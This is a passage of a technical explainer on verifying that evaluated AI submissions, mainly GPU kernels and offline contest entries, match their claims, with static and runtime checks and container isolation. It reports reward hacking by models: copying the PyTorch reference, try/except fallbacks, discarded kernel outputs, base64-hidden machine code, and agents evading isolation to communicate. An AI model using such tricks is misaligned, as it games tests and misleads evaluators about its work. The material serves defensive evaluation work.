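# Checking that an evaluated AI submission is the kind of artifact it claims to be

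## Why passing the tests does not show what a submission is

In most evaluations of software and machine-learning systems, a person or an AI system hands in a *submission*, which consists of code and often trained weights and data files. The evaluator's program, the *harness*, runs the submission on test inputs, compares its outputs with the right answers and records a score. The score is accompanied by a description, such as "a matrix-multiplication kernel written from scratch" or "a model that learned from the training set". This description is the *artifact claim*, which states what kind of thing the submission is. The harness checks the outputs, but often nobody has checked the artifact claim.

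Four substitutions can earn full marks while the claim is false:

- A programmer promises a custom *kernel*, a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one numerical operation or a few fused ones. The code turns out to call a *vendor library*, the ready-made optimised code that the hardware maker ships.
- A research team promises a model that learned a pattern from data. The weights file holds a *lookup table*: stored pairs of inputs and answers, which the program retrieves instead of computing anything.
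- Someone enters a compression contest with a tiny compressed file. The decompression program contains the test data.
- The author of a solver for logical formulas calls it general. Its code recognises the benchmark's files and returns stored verdicts.

All of these can happen even when the harness calculates scores correctly. They are forms of *reward hacking*, scoring well by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the intended task, and weak outcome checks are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models could hack 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues counted 4,889 hacked submissions out of 141,800 in three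 live contests for AMD GPU code before they added a layer of integrity checks. The exploits they describe include tampering with the timer, so not all of these were substitutions.

### Many programs pass the same tests

A smaller case than any of the four is a submission described as "this function uses trial division to check whether a number is prime". The harness tests it on five numbers.

```python
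import sympy
tests = {2: True, 9: False, 13: True, 21: False, 29: True}
def worked_out(n):
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1))
def borrowed(n):
    return sympy.isprime(n)
def looked_up(n):
    return n in (2, 13, 29)
for f in (worked_out, borrowed, looked_up):
    print(f.__name__, all(f(n) == answer for n, answer in tests.items()))
```

All three lines of output end in `True`, but only `worked_out` fits the claim. `looked_up` fails on 7, which is prime but not in its list. `borrowed` calls SymPy, a mathematics library, and agrees with trial division on any number a tester is likely to try.

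There are $2^{2^{32}}$ yes-or-no functions on 32-bit integers. Five tests fix the output on five inputs, which leaves $2^{2^{32}-5}$ functions that pass. Testing works in practice because testers assume the author tried to write the described program and at worst made mistakes. Mistakes tend to show up quickly. A program that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of randomly drawn inputs passes $k$ independent tests with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that probability is 59% after five tests and about 0.003% after a hundred.

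The assumption fails when there is a substitution. Someone who knows the test inputs can write a program, such as `looked_up`, that is right on those inputs and wrong on all others. Drawing inputs that nobody could predict prevents this. But for `borrowed`, $\varepsilon$ is zero everywhere, so no number of tests will reveal the substitution.

### Three questions inside an artifact claim

Whether a submission is what it claims to be is too coarse a question to test. It helps to split it into narrower ones: which code produces the results, what information the submission may use, and over what range of inputs the claim must hold.

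The kernel that calls a vendor library fails only on the code question. It uses no forbidden information, and it probably works on a wider range of inputs than a hand-written kernel would. The compressor fails on information. The contest is to restore the data from as few bytes as possible, but the decompression program contains a copy of the data that isn't counted in the size of the compressed file. The solver fails on range. Its author claimed it could handle formulas in general, but its stored verdicts cover only the formulas in the benchmark.

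A lookup table of training examples is a less tidy case. It breaks the range condition because it has no answer for inputs it doesn't contain, but it would also do badly on a proper held-out test. If it does well, either the test repeats training inputs or someone added the test's answers to the table. Adding the answers also breaks the information condition.

Of the three questions, only the range question is about the submission as a mathematical function, a mapping from inputs to outputs. If $f$ is the submission, $g$ the reference, $D$ the declared set of inputs and $T$ the test inputs, passing the tests shows that $f = g$ on $T$, but the claim requires $f = g$ on $D$. More and better tests narrow that gap. The code and information questions are about how the program produces its outputs and where its contents came from, and both answers can differ between programs that compute the same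 function.

### GPU kernels and KernelBench

Much of the recent evidence on substitution comes from GPU kernels, where the code question arises most clearly. Researchers mostly write neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library. To multiply two matrices with a line such as `torch.matmul(A, B)`, PyTorch launches a kernel that specialists have already tuned, often one from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations. NVIDIA's cuDNN library covers neural-network operations such as convolution. New kernels take a long time to write, which is why people are interested in having language models write them. The first FlashAttention kernel, a fast implementation of the central operation in Transformer models, came out five years after the Transformer.

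*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that much of this work uses. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer might fuse into one kernel, and 50 whole network architectures. Each task supplies a PyTorch class named `Model`, and the language model must return a replacement named `ModelNew`. One task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. In the sample answer, each GPU thread computes one cell of the output by looping over its 131,072 products and adding them up.

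The harness generates five sets of random inputs of the prescribed shape and compares the two programs' outputs within a tolerance. It then times both, averaging 100 runs, and computes the *speedup*, the reference's running time divided by the submission's. The headline score is the share of the $N$ tasks on which the submission is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the reference:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

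This formula does not depend on whose kernel ran. A `ModelNew` that only calls `torch.matmul` is correct, with a speedup of about 1. It gets no credit under fast₁, but a model in training still benefits from submitting it if correctness is also rewarded. *Kevin* (2025), by Carlo Baronio and colleagues, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. During training, the model copied the PyTorch reference and received the reward for a correct answer at 1.0× speed.

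Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each, instead of the original five. Fifty kernels passed all five of the original tests, and the same fifty passed all hundred. Nineteen produced wrong values every time, and the rest had the wrong output shape, crashed or did not compile. No kernel passed some tests and failed others, so five inputs seem to be plenty for catching honest errors. But a wrapper around cuBLAS would also pass every test. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. That limit hardly matters for checking what kind of code was submitted, because even a perfect equivalence checker would approve the wrapper.

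Checking that a submission contains a custom kernel is also not enough. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU code, and catalogued six kinds of fake. In one, the standard PyTorch operator does the computation and a custom kernel only copies the result. In another, a custom matrix multiplication runs, but the program discards its output. In a third, a branch appears to choose between the standard attention operator and an optimised kernel, but its condition always selects the standard operator.

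That third fake shows why evaluators need two families of checks. A *static check* inspects source code, binaries or data files without running them. A *dynamic check* observes or experiments on the submission while it runs. A text search would pass the branching program, because the code contains a custom attention kernel and a call to it. A record of the kernels that actually ran would not include that kernel. Static checks can also catch what dynamic checks miss. A run exercises only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a reader can spot the solver's special branch for benchmark files without having any of those files. KernelBench's maintainers added a static checker in January 2026, with a warning in its description that it did not replace runtime checks.

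### Whether a library call breaks the rule

Calling cuBLAS is ordinary good engineering. Whether it counts as a substitution depends on the evaluator's written rules, which vary between evaluators.

KernelBench has changed its position on library calls. The 2025 paper allows any programming library, and the prompt told models that they could replace some operators and leave others unchanged. That is sensible advice for a network with dozens of operators, but in a single-operator task, a model that leaves the operator unchanged has only returned the code it was given. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later update from the benchmark's makers at Stanford, lists reward-hacking patterns, starting with calling torch or cuBLAS instead of writing CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU code. It says such calls "sidestep the challenge entirely". This fits the stated purpose of the single-operator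 tasks, which was to get open-source alternatives to closed kernels like cuBLAS, and the prompt did ask for custom CUDA operators. Still, the paper's permission to use "any programming library" is a reasonable defence for a model that called cuBLAS.

*Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) lets users choose whether a submission may keep some operators in PyTorch or must replace every computational operator. The first setting is practical for anyone who just wants the fastest system, while the second suits a training run or a test of what a model can write. The checker can therefore treat the same code pattern as a warning or an error. A reviewer of the change had asked for this flexibility, arguing that avoiding PyTorch altogether might be too hard for whole architectures.

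The clearest disagreement is between two NVIDIA papers. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 59 KernelBench tasks. They call library-only solutions functionally valid but exclude them because the evaluation targets custom kernel development, and the exclusion changes the reported speedups a good deal. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) accept solutions built on cuBLAS, on cuDNN and on CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open templates for matrix kernels. Hari and three co-authors worked on both papers.

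The two rules are consistent because they serve different purposes. Hari and colleagues want to know whether a language model can write a kernel. SOL-ExecBench measures how close a program's running time comes to the minimum the hardware permits, so a library call is as acceptable as any other code. A benchmark that allows library calls can still prohibit other things. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions to their benchmark contained precompiled machine code disguised as text, which hid it from anyone reviewing the source.

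An evaluator who wants a checkable claim therefore has to specify more than "a custom kernel". "At least one kernel defined in the submitted files must run" is easy to check, but the fake that copies a finished result satisfies it. "No kernel from cuBLAS, cuDNN or PyTorch may run during the timed call" is much stricter, and would also reject a submission with custom kernels for nine of its ten operators and a library call for the tenth. Neither wording is right in every case, but the evaluator has to choose the wording before the check. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds the library call will have no rule for judging it.

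### Specialisation and recognition

The range of inputs a submission handles needs the same care, because fast code is usually specialised for a narrow range. A programmer who knows that a matrix will always be 256 × 131,072 can divide the work to suit those dimensions and leave out the code for other sizes. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the post that introduced the benchmark, treats this as legitimate because the project's goal is to produce specialised kernels, so the harness checks correctness only at the stated shapes. The values in the matrices are random, and a submission has to be correct for whatever values it receives.

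An early version of the *inference rules* for MLPerf, an industry benchmark of machine-learning speed, prohibits systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently for it. It also prohibits implementations from encoding any information about the content of the input dataset.

One workable check is to state when the program is correct without mentioning the test set. A program that is correct for all matrices of a given shape passes this check, while one that is correct only for the 500 formulas in the test set fails. By this standard, even a lookup table can be legitimate if, for example, the declared inputs are the 256 possible values of a byte and the table covers them all.

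Some real submissions fall close to the line between a flawed kernel and gaming. Hari and colleagues had a language model sort kernels into those with no issues, minor issues and gaming. The minor issues included kernels that assume a tensor (an array of numbers) lies in one unbroken block of memory. Such a kernel works on everything the harness supplies but would fail on a slice of a larger tensor. They accepted these because the computation was substantially the intended one and the flaw was unlikely to have much effect on speed. They rejected kernels that replace a complicated function with a straight line or a constant fitted to the benchmark's input shape. Both kinds are correct on a narrower range of inputs than the reference, but a user could at least read about the memory assumption in the documentation and respect it, whereas the fitted line replaces the computation itself.

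Sometimes the fault lies in the task. One KernelBench problem multiplies matrices, takes the maximum along a dimension, subtracts the mean along that same dimension and applies GELU. Taking the maximum leaves the dimension with length one, so the mean along it is the entry itself and the subtraction gives zero. Since GELU(0) = 0, the output is zero for every possible input. A kernel that skips the matrix multiplication and writes zeros is therefore correct over the whole declared input range. It uses no forbidden information, and all of its code is its own. Hari and colleagues concede that one could call this a valid optimisation, but it is not the one they wanted, and they dropped the problem after models kept finding the shortcut.

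Scaling Intelligence Lab shows, with approval, a kernel that also uses an algebraic shortcut valid for every input. The task is to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the kernel scales each row instead of multiplying by all the zeros, for a speedup of more than 12×. Unlike the all-zero problem, this task leaves some work after the algebra, so it still measures how well the submission does that work. It makes sense to rewrite the all-zero problem, as the update to KernelBench did for several tasks like it. In some of those, a softmax, which rescales numbers to sum to one, came after a global mean and so returned only ones.

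## Running submissions offline in prize competitions

An evaluator can control what information a submission uses by running it on a machine that cannot access the forbidden information. Large machine-learning contests already do this. In an offline code competition, each entrant submits a program instead of a list of answers, and the organiser runs it without an internet connection on test inputs that no entrant has seen. Many of these contests take place on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions.

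### One entry from start to finish

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. A program receives the screen as a grid of at most 64 × 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and receives the next screen. It has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, rewards open-source solutions in a yearly Kaggle contest. ARC Prize's guide for entrants and the unofficial *ARC-AGI-3 Kaggle Gateway Deployment Specification* describe the path of an entry:

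1. The entrant writes an agent in a single Python file and attaches whatever else it needs, such as the weights of a language model. Software packages also have to come from attached files, because the installer can't download anything.
2. Kaggle runs the entry once to confirm that the code works. The entrant can watch this run, which produces only a placeholder output file.
3. The entrant clicks "Submit to Competition", which uses up a daily submission. Kaggle runs the entry again, this time on hidden games.
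4. In the second run, the agent exchanges screens and actions with a *gateway*, a separate program that runs the games. The gateway records the actions and writes the output file.
5. The entrant receives a score.

The gateway keeps the record of results because an agent that wrote its own results file could report wins it never achieved. The agent can change the gateway's record only by playing. A contest with written questions can use a simpler setup, in which the program writes its own answer file. This is safe because the program has no access to the answer key.

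The notebook follows a different path in each run, so a successful first run is weak evidence about what the agent does in the second.

### Limits and prize conditions in 2026

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a similar contest for models that solve competition mathematics. It attracted over 4,000 teams this year and awarded over $2.5 million, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller offshoot in which entrants submit a program that examines someone else's model. The program must predict whether a model that answered a problem correctly would still answer correctly if the problem were changed.

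None of these contests allows internet access during evaluation, but their other limits vary a good deal. The figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) and those for the third AIMO Progress Prize from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), both written by entrants.

| Contest | Hardware | Time limit | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU with 96 GB of memory; 176 GB of ordinary memory | 9 hours in total | Undisclosed games |
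| AIMO Progress Prize 3 | One H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory | 5 hours in total | 50 problems |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge | Eight GPUs, 32 processor cores, 512 GB of ordinary memory | 1 hour per problem | 30 unpublished problems |

These limits are tight. Nitarach entered gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose weights took up about 75 of the 80 GB. After setting aside 15 minutes for start-up and delays, Nitarach had 342 seconds for each problem. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warns in *GPT OSS on Kaggle* that the same model runs slowly on the contest's hardware, and advises entrants to call it only for selected decisions. An agent that overruns the time limit fails the whole run.

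ARC Prize offers $2 million across three tracks in 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 track awards $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and the money carries over to the next contest if nobody wins it. Another $75,000 goes to the top scores, and $75,000 more to leading entrants who publish their solutions by two deadlines during the contest. The older track for static puzzles has a $150,000 bonus for a score of 85%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

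To win a prize, entrants must release their own code and methods under a licence that lets anyone reuse the work without conditions, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Third-party components, such as a language model, need only an open-source licence that permits sharing. Entrants must publish before they receive their official private scores, so they can't base the decision to reveal a method on how well it did.

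AIMO's first Progress Prize, in 2024, made prizes conditional on publishing code, methodology, data and model parameters, according to *The Progress Prize*, a page from XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the competition. The data are probably the most useful of these for checking an artifact claim. Published weights let other people run a model, but with the training data they can also search for test problems or try to retrain the model.

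The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest for programs that repair real software, built the test from GitHub bug reports that they collected after the submission deadline. Entrants could not include fixes for bugs that nobody had reported yet, whereas a secret test that already exists can leak. The drawback is that everyone has to wait for enough new bug reports to accumulate.

### What each restriction excludes

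Without a network connection, a submission can't forward a question to a larger model on a company's servers, pass it to a person who types in an answer, or download a solution posted during the contest. Blocking the network also stops a submission from sending the hidden questions to the entrant, who could then solve them at leisure and attach the answers to the next submission.

The hardware limit supports the network rule, because an entrant with unlimited memory could include the larger model in the submission. A program can keep part of an oversized model in ordinary memory and move it to the GPU in pieces, but this is too slow to be practical under the time limit. The time limit also restricts how many attempts a program can make at each problem. Nitarach, whose best score was 42, ran eight attempts at each problem and took a weighted vote. In an analysis by the AIMO hosts that Nitarach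 cites, the same model solved about 49 of the 50 hidden problems at least once in a hundred attempts.

Answers stored for the public inputs are useless on hidden ones, so the solver that recognises benchmark files and returns stored verdicts would gain nothing from its table. Hidden inputs also expose milder forms of fitting to the public examples. Banwait's agent averaged 63.5% in a single pass through the 25 public games but scored 16.53 on the hidden ones. The hidden score gives later levels more weight, so the two numbers don't measure the exact size of the drop. A drop like this can happen without stored answers, because anyone who spends months improving an agent on 25 games will make choices that suit those games.

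An offline rerun therefore helps answer the information and range questions in an artifact claim, but not the code question. A "custom" GPU kernel that calls cuBLAS still runs offline, because the library is already installed on the organiser's machine.

### How organisers enforce the isolation

Standard Linux tools supply most of what an organiser needs. The main one is a *container*, a group of processes with its own view of the file system, the network and the other programs on the machine. Štefánik and colleagues ask entrants to submit containers, which run on the organisers' servers. A command to start one with Docker, a common container program, might look like this:

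```bash
docker run --gpus 1 --memory 176g \
  --network none --read-only \
  --security-opt seccomp=allowed_calls.json \
  -v /contest/entry_42:/entry:ro \
  -v /contest/hidden_inputs:/inputs:ro \
  -v /contest/results_42:/output \
  contest-image python /entry/main.py
```

The option `--network none` gives the container no network connection to the outside. This is much stronger than forbidding certain Python libraries, because any library needs an external network interface to make an outside connection, and the container has none.

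The three lines that start with `-v` attach folders to the container. Two of them end in `ro`, for read-only, so the submission can read its own files and the hidden inputs but can't alter either. It can write to the output folder, which is the only folder the organiser collects. The right answers stay outside the container, and the organiser compares them with the output after the program has stopped. A timer should also run outside, where the submission can't interfere with it.

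The `seccomp` line loads a system-call filter. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process. Containers share the operating system of the machine they run on, so a flaw in how it handles one rarely used call could let a program escape the container. The filter blocks calls that a contest entry has no reason to make, such as those that attach new file systems or inspect other processes.

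An interactive contest can't cut off the network so completely. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has to reach the gateway, so the organiser needs a private network with the gateway as its only other member. Isolation then also depends on the gateway, because the agent could get online through it if it had its own internet connection and forwarded whatever it received.

Scores also reveal some information about the hidden answers. An entrant could submit a program that answers only the first question and learn from the score whether the answer was right. A score out of 50 has 51 possible values, so each submission reveals at most $\log_2 51 \approx 5.7$ bits. The 42 submissions that Nitarach made to AIMO could reveal at most about 238 bits. To reduce this leakage, organisers limit the number of submissions, as Štefánik and colleagues plan to do. They can also award the prizes on a second hidden set, as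 the first AIMO Progress Prize did with Kaggle's private leaderboard.

Submission limits also reduce the role of luck, because the best of many public scores is a poor estimate of how good a program is. Nitarach's baseline scored between 34 and 42 over 21 runs, and Nitarach estimates a 5.6% chance that a single run reaches 42. Over 42 runs, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 91%.

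Before a contest opens, an organiser can test its isolation by submitting entries that try to open a network connection, overwrite an input file or read another team's folder, and checking that each attempt fails. These tests are needed because isolation can fail unnoticed. For example, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

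### What entrants can still carry in

Even perfect isolation during the run doesn't limit how an entrant produced the files attached to a submission. Entrants prepare these files on their own computers, with no restriction on network, hardware or time. They can ask the strongest hosted model to write the agent's code, or train a small model on a large model's answers. The contest's rules may allow both, but a claim that the program "works without outside help" is then true only while the organiser is running it.

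Attached files can also hold test answers, if the entrant has obtained them, as the original winners of Kaggle's PetFinder contest had. Fifty whole-number answers fit in 200 bytes, while the weights that Nitarach attached were more than 300 million times larger. Some contests, such as OpenAI's Parameter Golf, cap the total size of a submission, but a contest for large language models has to accept very large files.

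ARC Prize says that its hidden games can't be memorised. This is true as long as the games stay secret and differ enough from the public ones. But an agent can still contain strategies written for particular public games that sometimes also work on hidden games with similar mechanics. This could be general skill or a partial lookup, depending on how general the strategy is, and you can't tell which from the score.

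Publishing the code lets a reader find a branch that recognises a particular game, but a reader can't do the same with billions of numerical weights. In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest that allows only base models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, which it calls fully open. The developers of these models publish the training data as well as the weights, so anyone can search the data for problems that resemble the test. The announcement gives no reason for the restriction, but this is a clear advantage.

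Štefánik and colleagues plan a contest to determine whether top-performing AIMO entries, which have already passed an offline test on hidden problems, reason reliably or depend on brittle shortcuts. Entrants are allowed to examine the models' internals. Early results are modest. On a sample of the task where guessing is right half the time, a classifier using a model's internal activations reached 58% accuracy, and one using the model's confidence reached 69%. Neither is accurate enough to replace a check on what went into the weights.

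### Excluding the strongest models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their best models only through their own servers, so the rule against network access excludes those models even if nobody would have cheated with them. The winning score measures what an open system can do on one machine in a few hours, which may be far below what AI can do.

In the second AIMO Progress Prize, the best Kaggle entry solved 34 of 50 problems. Nitarach reports that commercial models with enough computing power solved all 50. ARC Prize reported in its 2025 review that the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while the best verified commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20. Some of this difference comes from spending eleven times as much per task on the commercial model.

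On ARC-AGI-3, systems built on hosted models have much higher reported scores than offline entries, but the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the model. Banwait lists hosted systems with scores between 36 and 100, against 16.53 for Banwait's own offline entry and 1.21 for the winner of the first mid-contest prize. One hosted system, Prime Agent, scored 95.5 with Claude Opus 5, but when Banwait adapted its published code to run offline, it never scored above 0.27. The developers of the hosted systems reported their own scores, on public games and with no time limit, so the gap also includes the effects of the contest's time limit and hidden games.

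First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran hosted systems and one open-weight system on the same ten unpublished problems in October. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. The open-weight system, built on Kimi K3, solved none. One system is weak evidence about open models in general, but this comparison is better than the one for ARC-AGI-3 because the conditions were equal.

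Organisers who want to measure hosted models have to loosen the isolation. ARC Prize does this in a separate programme, ARC Prize Verified. It reserves its private tasks for the offline contest and tests hosted models on "semi-private" tasks, which it sends to the companies' servers under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It caps each run at $10,000 and accepts commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has less to gain from fitting its model to one benchmark. By default it gives the models no tools, and it specifically excludes web search because a query could put a semi-private task on the internet.

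Independent developers can also apply with programs that call hosted models. They must publish the full solution and supply a Kaggle notebook that runs with one click. The organiser checks the code for calls to unknown services, replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones and runs the notebook within 12 hours. The public and semi-private scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, and within 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the public games are harder. A program with stored answers to the public tasks would fail this comparison by a wide margin.

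These checks are reasonable, but they replace a technical barrier with trust. When a program runs offline, the organiser knows that no person or second model is answering, but only the company can see what happens to a task sent to its server. ARC Prize admits far fewer systems to this programme than to the contest, and it protects itself partly by choosing well-known providers. Everyone else can post results on a community leaderboard, but in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) the foundation says that it won't verify these results by default and cautions against reading them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

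The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, also has a track for AI models. Each organisation runs its own model on its own computers, with three problems to solve in each six-hour window (IOAI, 2026). Kaggle then scores the solutions in a fixed environment like the one used for the students' entries. This lets hosted models take part while every solution is scored the same way. The organisation must declare whether its model used the internet, search tools or outside libraries. But the fixed environment covers only the solution, so the account of how the model produced it depends on that declaration.

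## Inspecting code and files without running them

Offline reruns don't settle whether a submission's code is what it claims to be. Examining the submission before running it is the least resource-intensive way to investigate this. Static checks usually take well under a second and need no GPU. They range from searching for forbidden words to tracing every function call from the entry point.

### Searching the text

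The *Kevin* team turned to text patterns after its models had found ways to pass without writing a kernel. The team scored each answer by

$$S = 0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{correct})$$

so a copy of the PyTorch reference earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. An honest kernel at half the reference's speed earned 0.8, and an honest kernel with a bug earned nothing. Training then compares the answers to one problem with each other. If 15 of 16 answers fail and the other is a copy, the copy lands √15 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the model learns to copy.

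The team added three rules, each of which sets the score to zero if the answer contains certain words:

- **`torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`.** This targets answers that just call the PyTorch operator, such as `torch.nn.ReLU()`.
- **`try` or `except`.** Some answers put a broken CUDA kernel in a `try` block and the PyTorch operator in the `except` block. The operator was a *fallback*, a path by which a submission hands the work to existing code.
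- **`pass`.** Some answers defined a class that inherited everything from the reference and had an empty body, which Python programmers write as `pass`.

On tasks with several operations, even the stronger model wrote kernels only for the simple steps and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The team therefore gave a score of zero to any answer that used a PyTorch functional operator.

These rules can reject valid code and miss invalid code. Taken literally, the first would reject the team's own showcase kernel, which defines a class derived from `torch.nn.Module`. The prompt made exceptions for parameters, containers and initialisation, so the real check presumably did too. A simple text search for `try` also matches "entry", and one for `pass` matches a comment about a "second pass over the data". But the search for `pass` misses a class that inherits from the reference and has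 only a comment string as its body.

KernelBench's static checker from January 2026 builds on the same rules. Calling `validate_kernel_static(code, backend="cuda")` returns a verdict, a list of errors and a list of warnings. The checker searches the code with regular expressions (text patterns with wildcards) for the Kevin bypasses, PyTorch operators that perform computation, and reduced numerical precision. It also requires some sign that the code is written in the declared language, such as CUDA. It permits the parts of `torch.nn` that only give a model its structure, such as `nn.Module` and `nn.Parameter`, but blocks layers that compute, such as `nn.Linear` and `nn.Conv2d`.

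simonguozirui, who wrote most of it, warns that the list is "by no means complete" and doesn't replace runtime checks. Users have to switch the checker on. One reviewer wanted it to parse the code instead of searching the text. simonguozirui replied that text patterns already catch many problems and can scan large collections of existing kernels quickly. That makes them a sensible first filter, but a model in training will soon find another spelling. `from torch import nn` doesn't contain the string `torch.nn`, and `x.relu()` doesn't mention torch at all.

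### Parsing the code

A parser turns source code into a *syntax tree*, in which every import, function call and `try` statement is a separate, labelled node. The tree leaves out comments, and the contents of a string can't be mistaken for code, so a rule that searches for `try` statements finds all of them and nothing else. The checker can also use the import lines to resolve `F.relu` to `torch.nn.functional.relu`.

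Several recent systems parse kernels before running them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a gate that uses `ast`, Python's standard module for syntax trees, to inspect every candidate before compilation. *CodeChecker*, which combines parsing with text patterns, requires a submission to define and launch a kernel, and forbids PyTorch computation in the `forward()` method. According to its documentation, the runtime verifier doesn't detect violations of these and other conventions.

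*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts static analysis first of four evaluation stages, before compilation, correctness tests and timing. Passing this stage earns only 0.02 of the 1.30 available points, but evaluation stops at the first failure, so a submission that bypasses its kernel can't earn the other 1.28.

A syntax tree also makes it practical to use an *allowlist*, which names the permitted operations and rejects everything else. A list of forbidden operations has to cover every way of multiplying two matrices in PyTorch, including `torch.matmul(a, b)`, `torch.mm(a, b)`, `a.matmul(b)` and `a @ b`. An allowlist only has to include what a legitimate wrapper needs, such as allocating the output and reading its shape. If the checker's author forgets an operation, an allowlist wrongly rejects a legitimate program,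 whereas a list of forbidden operations wrongly accepts a program that breaks the rules.

Python's syntax tree doesn't record types, so a checker that relies on it can't distinguish whether `a * b` multiplies two integers to set the number of threads to start or two tensors with a billion entries. Forbidding multiplication would reject nearly every legitimate wrapper, but permitting it lets PyTorch do some of the arithmetic.

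### Imports and compiled files

Import lists are useful when the claim excludes a particular library. In the earlier prime-number example, `borrowed` contains no suspicious logic, but the line `import sympy` reveals the excluded library.

Compiled files also contain a kind of import list. A shared library on Linux names the other libraries that it needs, and its *symbol table* names the functions that it takes from them. Three standard commands show this information for a compiled GPU extension:

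```bash
readelf -d kernel.so | grep NEEDED       # libraries it loads
nm -D -C --undefined-only kernel.so      # functions it takes from them
cuobjdump --dump-elf-symbols kernel.so   # names in its own GPU code
```

If the second list contains `cublasSgemm_v2`, the extension can call cuBLAS to multiply matrices. The list of libraries is less informative, because nearly every PyTorch extension needs PyTorch's own libraries to handle tensors, and those libraries load cuBLAS. A reviewer can use the third list to check that the kernel named in the artifact claim exists.

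A program can avoid this check if it opens a library by name while running, which leaves no entry in either of the first two lists. Its author can also avoid the check by copying the library's code into the file. Triton kernels normally have no binary to inspect beforehand, because Triton compiles them during the run.

The disguised machine code that Lin and colleagues found in SOL-ExecBench submissions also gets around an ordinary symbol check. The submissions stored the code as base64, which represents binary data as ordinary text. At run time, they decoded the string and loaded the result through `ctypes`, Python's interface to compiled libraries, or `cuModuleLoadData`, a CUDA function that loads GPU code. A reviewer who reads the source sees a call that loads a long string, which could hold an original kernel or one copied from cuBLAS.

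To counter a compiled file hidden in source code as base64 text, a checker can forbid the functions that load it, reject very long strings, or decode them and look for binaries. Compiled files in the ELF format start with the same few bytes, so their base64 text starts with `f0VMR`, but splitting or scrambling the string defeats a search for that prefix. It is more reliable to accept only source code, have the evaluator compile it, and forbid any other way of loading machine code.

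### Following calls from the entry point

A submission can satisfy a rule that requires a kernel by including one that it never calls. *Reachability analysis* checks whether a chain of references leads from the entry point (the function or class that the harness uses) to the kernel. Tehrani and colleagues first parse the code and list the kernels, which they recognise by the marker `@triton.jit` or by the PyTorch function that registers CUDA code. They then collect every name mentioned in the entry class, every name mentioned in the definitions of those names, and so on until they find no new ones. If none of the collected names is a kernel, the reward is zero.

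The following program does this for a fake submission that multiplies two matrices in PyTorch and uses a custom kernel to copy the result. It also checks the submission's PyTorch calls against a one-item allowlist.

```python
import ast
source = '''
import torch, triton
@triton.jit
def copy_kernel(src, dst, n): ...
def triton_copy(t):
    out = torch.empty_like(t)
    copy_kernel[(1,)](t, out, t.numel())
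    return out
class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, a, b):
        return triton_copy(torch.matmul(a, b))
'''
defs = {d.name: d for d in ast.parse(source).body
        if isinstance(d, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.ClassDef))}
kernels = {name for name, d in defs.items()
           if any(ast.unparse(x) == "triton.jit" for x in d.decorator_list)}
seen, todo = set(), ["ModelNew"]
while todo:
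    name = todo.pop()
    if name in defs and name not in seen:
        seen.add(name)
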